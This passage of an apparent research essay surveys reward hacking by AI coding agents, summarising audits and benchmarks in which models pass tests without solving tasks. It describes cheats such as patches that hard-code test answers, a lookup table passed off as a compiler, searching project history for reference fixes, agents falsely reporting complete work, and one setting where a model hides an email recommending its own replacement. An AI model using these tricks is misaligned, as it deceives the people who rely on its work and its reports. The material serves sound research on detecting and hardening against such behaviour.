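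Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, tested 79 specifications in GR(1), a restricted class of formulas that allows efficient synthesis, and found that this problem was common. They measured how often the formulas allow a controller to block its environment, not how often a synthesized controller does so. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, later showed how to synthesize controllers that leave the environment's assumptions achievable even when the specification doesn't require it.

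Synthesis tools are far more thorough than a trained policy because they analyse every possible move in the model they are given. If the only way to satisfy the formula is to block the environment, the tool will find that strategy and report success, whereas a policy might never try it. But when blocking and taking turns both satisfy the formula, the tool does not favour blocking. Training would be equally neutral only if both strategies passed equally often. If waiting for the other robot sometimes exceeded a time limit and blocking always passed, training would favour blocking.

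### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

The same logical loophole can occur by accident when people design the system themselves. Hardware engineers use model checkers, which examine every state a design can reach to determine whether it satisfies a formula, such as one requiring that every request is eventually granted. If no request can ever occur, the design satisfies this formula "vacuously" and passes the check.

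Beer, Ben-David and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that, in their experience, about 20% of formulas typically held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each case pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. This figure is one group's rule of thumb. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which the people doing the verification did not regard every vacuous result as a problem.

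Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that vacuities are also common in specifications written for synthesis. Removing the vacuous parts sometimes made synthesis much faster. Such a redundant clause may slow synthesis, but it does not give an optimizer a new way to exploit the specification.

The 20% figure comes from engineers who were trying to build working hardware, so those formulas became vacuous by mistake. An optimizer rewarded for every formula that holds could gain by making more of them vacuous, provided it controlled the condition. It could not do this with requests that arrive from outside, because the design cannot prevent them. But if a formula covers only requests that the design has accepted, a design that accepts none will pass. The human rate is likely to be too low for formulas whose condition the design controls. An engineer can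 look for these before training by asking whether a design that does nothing would satisfy each formula.

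## How the measured defect rate changes with the strength of the search

The measured defect rate depends on who searches for defects and how hard they search. A quick search, such as asking whether a design that does nothing would satisfy a formula, finds only the crudest defects. A harder search usually finds more. Given unlimited time, a searcher would find nearly every finite test suite defective, because a program can store the right answers for the tested inputs and do anything with the rest.

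The human defect rates also came from searches. Bell and Thayer's reviewers recorded only the problems they thought serious, and the students who formalised the Tamagotchi requirements reported about one ambiguity in seven. Auditors of coding benchmarks now use language models as the searchers, so they can change the model without changing the tests.

### Two attackers on the same 49 tasks

Rajan searched 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for tests that accept bad work, which the developers who screened the benchmark for OpenAI had not done. An attacking model received the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. For each task, it could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches in which the model had expressed reasonable confidence.

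Attackers sometimes return the true fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix in two stages. First, a program discarded patches whose changed lines matched the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. For the rest, another model wrote a short script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied between runs, and then ran the script on the attacker's patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix on any remaining input.

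The first attacker was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It produced 127 patches, and 25 patches passed across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Some of the hacks were blatant. One patch was supposed to handle blocks of binary data but always returned the word "memoryview". Another applied its security settings only if the file name exactly matched the one used in the test.

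Rajan then gave the same prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times. It hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, an average of 57.8%. The measured share of defective tests more than doubled, although the tests were the same.

The three runs also found somewhat different tasks. Together they hacked 35 of the 49 (71%), and 29 of those were hacked in at least two runs. This implies that 21 tasks were hacked in all three runs, 8 in exactly two and 6 in only one. An auditor who ran the attack once would get about the same percentage as in any other run, but would miss about a fifth of the tasks found across all three.

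### When a different result is a wrong one

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be acceptable. In one task, the reference fix returns an empty result for any empty collection, while the attacker's patch does so only for an empty list, the only case the problem report mentions. Rajan therefore also separately counted the tasks where the patch and the reference fix differed on an input that the report describes.

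| Attacker | Hackable, any input | Hackable, input described in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Both counts rise by a factor of about 2.6 from the older model to the newer one, so the increase doesn't come from a loose definition of a defect. Hiding the 30 lines of the reference fix from the newer model has nearly as large an effect, lowering its rate by almost half on the wider count and by slightly more on the narrower one. A policy in training would not normally see the reference fix, so the bottom row is closer to its situation.

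The narrower count leaves out patches that break something the report never mentions, such as a neighbouring function. The wider count includes harmless differences, and earlier work suggests that there may be many of these, or at least many differences that people cannot classify. Rajan's method of running both patches on new inputs comes from PatchDiff, a tool presented in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), PatchDiff found differences in 260 of 877 passing patches that three coding systems had written in the normal way. People examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

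Attackers trying to be wrong should produce a larger share of real errors. A person who read the older model's passing patches found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), between the two counts for that model, but nobody read the newer model's patches. The sample is small and comes from only two Python projects.

Models could pass most of the hackable tasks anyway. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run and 25.7% on the others. Rajan traced most of this difference to the fact that an attacker can hack a task only if it can write something that passes. In that run, Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks in total, including the 28 it hacked.

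In the simplified model of how hacks spread, the odds of hacking would multiply by about 1.6 each round at an honest pass rate of 63.5%, and by about 3.9 at 25.7%. The attacks found gaps mainly where honest pass rates were higher and the pressure to exploit the gaps would be weaker, so the audit is less alarming for training than it looks. The comparison is rough because the pass rates come from many different models and include some incorrect solutions that passed.

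Other audits also show that the measured defect rate depends on the attacker. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks. The attackers saw the task descriptions but not the checkers, and they hacked 323 tasks (16%). On a separate task about speeding up code, attackers who could read the checker succeeded twice with an exploit that attackers without access to it missed in 49 attempts. Rajan also used Sonnet 5.5 to attack newer benchmarks. It hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the version of SWE-Bench Pro that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing, but only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and those only after it had read the checkers.

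### What passes in ordinary work

Models are not usually told to write wrong programs. The 873 patches that Rajan examined from training data came from attempts to solve the task, and the 6.9% rate of wrong fixes among them was the result of a long process of elimination:

| Result for the 873 patches | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differed from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
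| Differed on an input described in the report | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by the first reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 patches that differed on a described input, the first reviewer called 60 wrong and 91 harmless, often because the output was only in another order or format, and could not decide on 18. By this count, even Rajan's narrower test for hackability flags more harmless patches than wrong ones when applied to ordinary work. A second reviewing model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The defect rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

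In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 26 of 485 patches wrong, or 5.4%. One of them set a cookie for every subdomain, even though the option it was fixing exists to prevent that. Both rates exclude patches whose text matched the reference fix. Counting those as correct would lower each rate by less than a percentage point, if the probed patches are typical. A third collection had a lower rate, 9 of 384, or 2.3%.

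These are shares of patches, whereas the attack rates are shares of tasks. One hackable task can have a hundred patches that are all correct. The difference in units matters most for DeepSWE, the one benchmark on which Rajan measured both attacks and ordinary work by leading models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each DeepSWE task has a hand-written checker that tests observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation.

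Sonnet 5.5 attacked 112 of the tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and hacked nine. As a sample of ordinary work, Rajan took 1,344 passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models on the public leaderboard. Two models screened the differences from the reference fix, and both classified the same 47 patches as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of these, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

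| What Rajan counted on DeepSWE | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that an attacker hacked | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Passing patches confirmed as wrong | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
| Tasks with at least one confirmed wrong patch | 8 of 103 (7.8%) |
| Passing patches that differed on a stated requirement | 542 of 1,344 (40.3%) |

Counted by task, the rates for deliberate attack and ordinary work are almost equal, although the rates in the first two rows differ ninefold. The 12 wrong patches from ordinary work were spread over eight tasks, and ordinary work had more chances to go wrong, with about 13 passing patches per task against two attacks. Those eight tasks are probably different from the nine that failed under attack. Rajan left out tasks that were already fixed or excluded, and 112 less nine is 103. If those nine were the ones left out, the 0.9% rate for ordinary work applies only to tasks that had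 already survived an attack.

The last row helps to explain a much larger disagreement. *TestJack* reports that 43.5% of 2,848 passing DeepSWE attempts violated the task's requirements. One model reads each attempt, writes new tests for requirements the attempt might have missed, and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second model then decides whether a failed test reflects a real requirement. An attempt counts as wrong if it fails one valid test. Rajan found differences on stated requirements in a similar share of patches, 40.3%, but then checked whether each difference made the fix wrong, and almost none did. The audits used different models and different versions of the benchmark, so the similarity between the two shares may be partly luck. Still, most of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% seems to come from how strictly the auditor defines an error.

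TestJack also measures how much an auditor misses by reading the specification alone. On three benchmarks, including DeepSWE, tests written from the task, its existing tests and the reference solution caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. The auditor found most of the gaps only by looking at attempted solutions.

No person labelled any of the patches behind Rajan's training-data and DeepSWE rates. The scripts that compared behaviour and the reviewers that judged the differences all came from one family of models, so they may miss the same errors. The review could only dismiss differences that a script had already found, so an error on an input that no script tried would not appear in any of these counts.

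### Why these are not rates after training

The attack rates show what a test suite permits when a capable model tries to beat it, but not how often a policy trying to earn reward would exploit it. The rates for ordinary work describe finished models, or data selected by a single pass through the tests. Repeated training against those tests could leave the rate of wrong passes roughly unchanged, as happened with the scattered mistakes in Zhang's experiment, or raise it steeply if one trick works on many tasks.

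The gap between what a model can do and what it tends to do is large, and it changes from one release to the next. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing attempts from ordinary benchmark runs. They recorded a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used an illegitimate route that affected its grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the most common violation was finding the reference solution in the project's history.

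Among 49 tasks that the compared Anthropic models had all passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had a violation in 11% of the 36 tasks it passed. Fable 5's rate on those 36 tasks was 67%, so most of the fall is not due to a change in the tasks. The rate for OpenAI's models also rose and then fell, from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then to none of 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models were able to find the solution in the project's history, but had stopped looking for it or stopped using it.

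Luo and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, because the models did not all have the same access to the network and the project history. Most of the exploits also relied on leaks rather than weak tests. But the figures make it hard to treat search strength as a single quantity that increases from one model to the next. An auditor who names the attacker also has to state what it was asked to do. In reinforcement learning, the reward can change what the model tends to do. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. If neither model could readily solve those tasks honestly, training that rewarded a pass would push the model back towards violations.

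### A search guided by visible tests

In some experiments, which are somewhat closer to training, a program generates many versions and keeps those that score best. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems from scratch, ranging in size from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

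Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the result the "reward hacking gap". An agent that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for a new version. In two of the three search strategies, the visible score determined which version to keep or build on. The model did not change, so it could not carry a trick over to the next task as a policy in training could.

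Nearly every agent ended with close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and were larger for bigger systems. Zhao and colleagues quantify this growth for the worst runs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size predicted even this gap only loosely (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

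Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the features themselves. The larger systems also had far fewer visible tests for their size. The smaller systems averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines, or roughly ten per thousand lines, while the larger ones averaged 54 for about 45,600, or roughly one per thousand. A human team with so few tests would probably leave more faults in a large system too.

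The typical gap stayed above zero at every step of the search, and among the worst runs it often widened. For example, in one run the agent's task was to write a C compiler. At an early stage it had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the compiler because its visible score was higher. With a smaller budget, the same search on the same tests might have delivered the real compiler.

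An earlier version of the study found a steeper trend in programs for graphics processors. The agents tried to make small routines run faster, and the hidden test was whether training a complete model also became faster. The share of tasks in which only the isolated routine became faster rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100 (the match with Rajan's 57.8% is a coincidence). Some of that rise would be expected, because a routine can't count as a false improvement until it shows an improvement, and more routines do so as the search goes on.

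### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests, but a simpler explanation fits their results at least as well for most of the gap, namely that the agents could not build the larger system. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests. If the gap mainly measured skill at exploiting tests, one would expect stronger models to have larger gaps. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. The usual fault was that features worked separately but failed together, and Zhao and colleagues state that the agent was not deliberately hacking in the case of the database.

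Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features. This should have helped if the agents could build the system and only lacked a reason to. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that some of the combinations were hard to get right.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked this more directly in *EvilGenie*. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, with some tests visible and others held out, and made cheating easy. In 14 cases an agent's program passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers classed seven of these as reward hacks, three as rules of thumb that could not solve the problem in general, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or had missed a case.

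Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. On the other 145 problems, two of the nine held-out test failures were hacks. These counts are very small, and competition problems are much smaller than SpecBench's systems, but they show that failing a held-out test is weak evidence of gaming when the visible tests are fair. Passing doesn't prove that a program is sound either, since three of the rule-of-thumb programs passed every visible and held-out test.

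A program can pass a smaller share of held-out tests than of visible ones even when nobody tuned it to pass the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues ran their C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. That project had used a different and much larger collection of test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but the collection its developers used contained only valid programs. The supervised project's tests therefore had the same kind of omission that an optimizer could exploit, although nobody had gamed them.

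Unsupervised agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. This is the closest SpecBench comes to a comparison with human involvement, but it favours the supervised project more than it should because half of the held-out tests came from the collection that project's developers had worked with.

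## Whether trained language models read charitably

A checker such as SpecBench's visible test suite cannot take intent into account, but the policy it scores may be able to. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including bug reports, code reviews and the fixes that followed them, so they can often infer what a vague request means. GenProg had no way to infer that people who want a sorted list also want to keep their numbers, whereas a current coding model normally would.

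Training reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not the specification's author intended it. But the policy generates the attempts, so how charitably it reads the specification affects how often a hack can be reinforced. If the policy nearly always attempts the intended task and usually succeeds, hacks are rare and earn little more reward than honest work. Each update changes the policy, though, so it may not keep reading the specification charitably.

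### Attackers that returned the correct fix

Rajan's audit gives some accidental evidence on this point. The attacking model had to pass a task's tests without solving the problem. In three runs where it could see none of the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched that fix except for details such as spacing and comments. When the prompt showed part of the fix and labelled it as the solution to avoid, only 6 of 141 passing patches (4%) matched the reference fix. The attacker often recognised that its patch was a real fix, and described one of its supposed exploits as a "minimal true fix".

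This is weak evidence of charity, since the attacker had instructions to get the task wrong. Rajan's explanation is that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. Suppose a function for sample variance divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1, and the tests check its results on five lists. Replacing *n* with *n* − 1 changes one expression. A wrong patch that passes has to treat those five lists differently from all others, for example by storing their answers, which takes more code. Because the existing function is already mostly correct, a small change that corrects those five results will usually correct the others too.

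The shortest patch that passes the tests can be wrong, as with GenProg's empty list, which takes less code to return than sorting does. The shortest passing patch is likely to be correct only if the tests rule out trivial answers and the existing code is already close to working. Small repairs to mature software often meet both conditions, but large programs written from scratch often do not. In SpecBench's compiler run, the table of stored answers was less than half as long as the real compiler it replaced.

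For small repairs, a policy may find the correct fix early because it is the easiest passing solution to write. This protection doesn't depend on the policy reading the specification charitably, so training is less likely to remove it.

### Gaps that a reader cannot fill by guessing

Human developers infer what they can and ask about the rest. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents also ask. They took 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. One query asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if the question was about that fact. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

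| Model | Queries, all facts given | Queries, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the missing facts. Trinh and colleagues think the models relied on common engineering patterns and were confident in the result. Human readers do the same when they settle on one meaning without noticing the others.

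The low pass rates exaggerate the weakness. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, and they kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. One unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each gap would resolve every gap in only about 13% of four-gap tasks. The benchmark measures how well agents notice that they can't infer a missing detail, not how well they infer intent when the context is sufficient.

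In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three facts from each of 419 programming problems. One problem now asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (*A* + *B*)² or *A*² + *B*. The annotators kept a deletion only if the remaining text could not reliably settle the question, so the benchmark also excludes gaps that a charitable reader could fill. All six models tested wrote far fewer correct programs from the incomplete text, and did better when they could ask questions. Models that were good at programming were not necessarily good at clarifying, and extra reasoning improved the code but barely helped the models spot ambiguities. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing questions, likewise reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide whether to ask.

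Models do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents, instructed to clarify critical details first, questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, at 67%.

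The 6% is not evidence of uncharitable reading, because the missing details included how to start the program and what form its output should take, which a human freelancer could not have guessed either. The agents also understood most of what the client told them. When Li and colleagues tested each agent on the requirements after the conversation, it answered incorrectly on only 2.8% to 6.4% of those the client had fully explained.

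A policy trained only against a test suite cannot get clarification, so it has to guess, and the reward doesn't distinguish a sensible guess from a lucky one.

### Tests that disagree with the task

EvilGenie shows more directly how agents behave when they can cheat. Gabor and colleagues let three commercial agents read most of the tests and edit the program that ran them. On the 145 problems with fair tests, the agents wrote special handling for particular tests in 0%, 0.7% and 2.1% of attempts. Between 21% and 37% of their submissions were genuine but incorrect. In most of these cases, the agent handed in a failing program when it could have tried to fake a pass.

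However, one of the agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4, wrote a rule of thumb that could not solve the problem in general in another 20.7% of its attempts. One such program searched thoroughly when the input was small and printed 0 whenever it was large, on the assumption that most large test cases had that answer. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but not blatant reward hacking.

On the nine problems with faulty tests, the agents special-cased the tests in two, three and four of their nine attempts, respectively. One of these problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For one input, every pair of the form (*A*, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so a program that doesn't special-case the test has almost no chance of passing. Gabor and colleagues concede that storing that answer in an otherwise correct program could reasonably count as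 harmless, because the program still solves the stated problem.

Gabor and colleagues also compare these results with ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests can be passed only with wrong answers. On its contest problems, GPT-5 hacked the tests in about 0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5%. On EvilGenie's nine faulty problems, they special-cased the tests in 44% and 33% of cases. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to store an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. If so, the models are using the problem statement to decide which faulty tests to satisfy, which is a form of charitable reading. But nine problems is a very small sample, and the two benchmarks gave the agents different instructions.

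### The same model with and without the tests

In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, all six runs without access to the tests produced the reusable library that the task text required. With access to the tests, the outcome depended on the agent and its instructions:

| Agent | Told that the tests were an aid, not the goal | Without that warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 runs bypassed the library | 2 of 3 |
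| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The one GPT-5.5 run in this table that kept to the library never ran the tests. In another run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Several agents reported at the end that they had delivered a complete library when they had not.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the bypassing by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, disabling the library's column-resizing code had no effect on the 29 resizing tests, because the demonstration page resized the columns itself. The same change to a library that Claude had built properly made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

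Claude left out work that the tests did not score, even in the four runs where it used the library throughout. It wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each of its three runs without the tests, but none in its six runs with them.

Nobody retrained the models between these runs, yet a model that read the task text charitably in one run could neglect the same text in another once it had a score to improve. A model may therefore become less charitable because a checker is available while it works, even without further training. Each cell of the table had only three runs, and the version without the warning also left out some guidance on how to work, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

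### Shortcuts on hard tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games so that a program could detect their use without a judge. In single-player games, a model could read a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the rules. In two-player games, it could read or alter its opponent's instructions. Each of 12 models played series of three games, and a series counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut at least once.

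On average, the models hacked 17.2% of the series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited bugs in the rules in 34.8% of the series that offered them, but altered the opponent's instructions in only 3.8%.

Roth and colleagues told the models to follow the rules of the game but deliberately did not say whether they could open other files, because real instructions rarely list everything they forbid. Their benchmark therefore partly measures how a model interprets instructions that neither allow nor forbid an action. Some of the hacks may have been innocent, since a model might open a file to see what it contains or trigger a bug by mistake.

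Further experiments with five of the models make it less likely that all of the hacks were innocent. When the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, the rate fell for every model but did not reach zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened. When three models played a series of ten word puzzles and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again.

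Most models also hacked more as the games became harder. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in software repair. Gui chose 20 tasks for their difficulty from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents worked offline on a copy of the project from which Gui had removed every trace of the later fix. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison still searched for the fix in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled. No model searched for the fix on two of the simpler tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

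Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately and, by contrast, flagged its behaviour on only one task, which involved a fault in how a program is built. Gui considered even that behaviour ordinary engineering. The tests included no OpenAI models.

Gui believes that the other models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not compare the models before and after training. Human developers also check whether somebody has already fixed a bug, and employers are usually glad when they find a fix. Searching for the fix violates the intent only because the environment is meant to train or test the ability to write one, and this unwritten rule is rather unusual.

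The simplified model of reinforcement assumes that the initial share of hacks is the same whatever the honest pass rate. If policies try more shortcuts on tasks they cannot do honestly, the model understates the danger in training, because a hard task may produce both more hacks to reinforce and a larger reward for each one relative to honest work.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

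The most direct evidence that training reduces charity comes from comparing models with their own earlier versions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this for four pairs of models, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want:

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
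|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
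| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a harmful action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

In each pair, the later model came from the earlier one through reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The later model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the other five.

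Part of this increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in complicated settings such as data entry to have a chance of gaming them. The OLMo models had the smallest increase, 32%. The earlier OLMo version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. The later version was also trained on preferences between answers, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of that increase.

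A larger uncertainty is whether the models had learned to game flawed checkers or had acquired a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell because they had no access to the developers' training environments. An experiment could settle this by training one copy of a model with flawed checkers and another with correct ones, then giving both copies new tasks. Zhang's comparison of small and large test sets had this design but offered no common trick to learn. Countdown-Code did offer one, and the Qwen models trained in it went on to hack other problems.

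Reinforcing certain hacks may also make a model more likely to behave harmfully elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code. As evidence, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite, among other work, a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues.

Training doesn't seem to destroy a model's understanding of what people want. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the relevant exploit, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already gamed rarely. In the sales setting it fell almost to zero. When the data-entry prompt told models to skip any task they could not do, all but Grok 4 invented answers less than 3% of the time. These instructions worked less well on the programming problems with a false test. They also depend on somebody foreseeing the exploit, and an engineer who foresaw it could often correct the checker.

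### Whether greater ability will offset the training

More capable models may read specifications more charitably because they are better at guessing intent, but results from SWE-Clar and SpecBench do not show that they will follow that intent when a shortcut earns more reward. Among the nine models in SWE-Clar, those that answered more questions about the requirements correctly also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89). In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Both findings concern what a model can understand and build.

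The evidence on shortcuts is mixed. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the highest share of games without hacking and had one of the lowest hack rates, 9.5%. GLM-5.1 won almost as many games without hacking but hacked in 25.9% of its series. Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones, but found no clear trend over time across all developers. They also warn that the newer models may have shifted their hacking to problems harder than those in the benchmark.

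A model's record in one setting also poorly predicts its behavior in another. In EvilGenie, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked problems with fair tests unusually often. But in the eight settings studied by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, it was one of the two models that gamed least.

More reasoning does not seem to make a model read specifications more charitably. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six gamed their tasks more at the high setting, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If gaming were mostly a hasty mistake, more reasoning should have reduced it.

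So better understanding does not reliably lead to charitable behaviour, and what the training rewards probably matters more. The reward need not work against charity. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. On tasks kept out of training, the model asked better questions and completed more of the work. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. However, they tested this on only 30 tasks of each kind, and the reward required a list of the gaps in every specification, which a developer on a real project could use to fill the gaps directly.

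Claude Fable 5.1 had fewer violations on SWE-Bench Pro than Claude Fable 5, which shows that a developer's newer model can take fewer shortcuts than its predecessor. Further training against a checker that rewards those shortcuts could reverse the improvement. If an engineer measures how charitably a policy reads its specification before starting a training run, they would therefore have to measure it again during the run, on tasks hard enough that the policy might take shortcuts.

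## Correcting the specification while work is under way

Measuring a policy again during training helps only if somebody acts on the result. The people who run training do, which raises an objection to any simple comparison with human projects. Human failure rates come from finished work, after developers had asked questions and testers had sent programs back. The contractor on the cancelled Dutch project, for example, held workshops with the customer. An attack on an untouched test suite measures the specification before any correction. A fair comparison would count the failures that remain after correction in both cases.

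Engineers can start correcting a specification for an optimizer before training. They try to exploit the checker, add tests for the gaps they find, and confirm that each new test accepts the reference fix and rejects the wrong fix. During training, they watch for exploits and repair the checker when they find one.

### Attacking the checker before training

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the repair of checkers before training. They moved grading into a separate container, so an agent could submit output files but not alter the tests. An attacking model then read the checker and tried to earn full marks without doing the task. Whenever it succeeded, a repairing model changed the checker or the list of accepted files. Each change had to pass a review, and the revised checker had to accept a set of known honest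 solutions and a new solution from a model that saw only the task description. The attacking model then started again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

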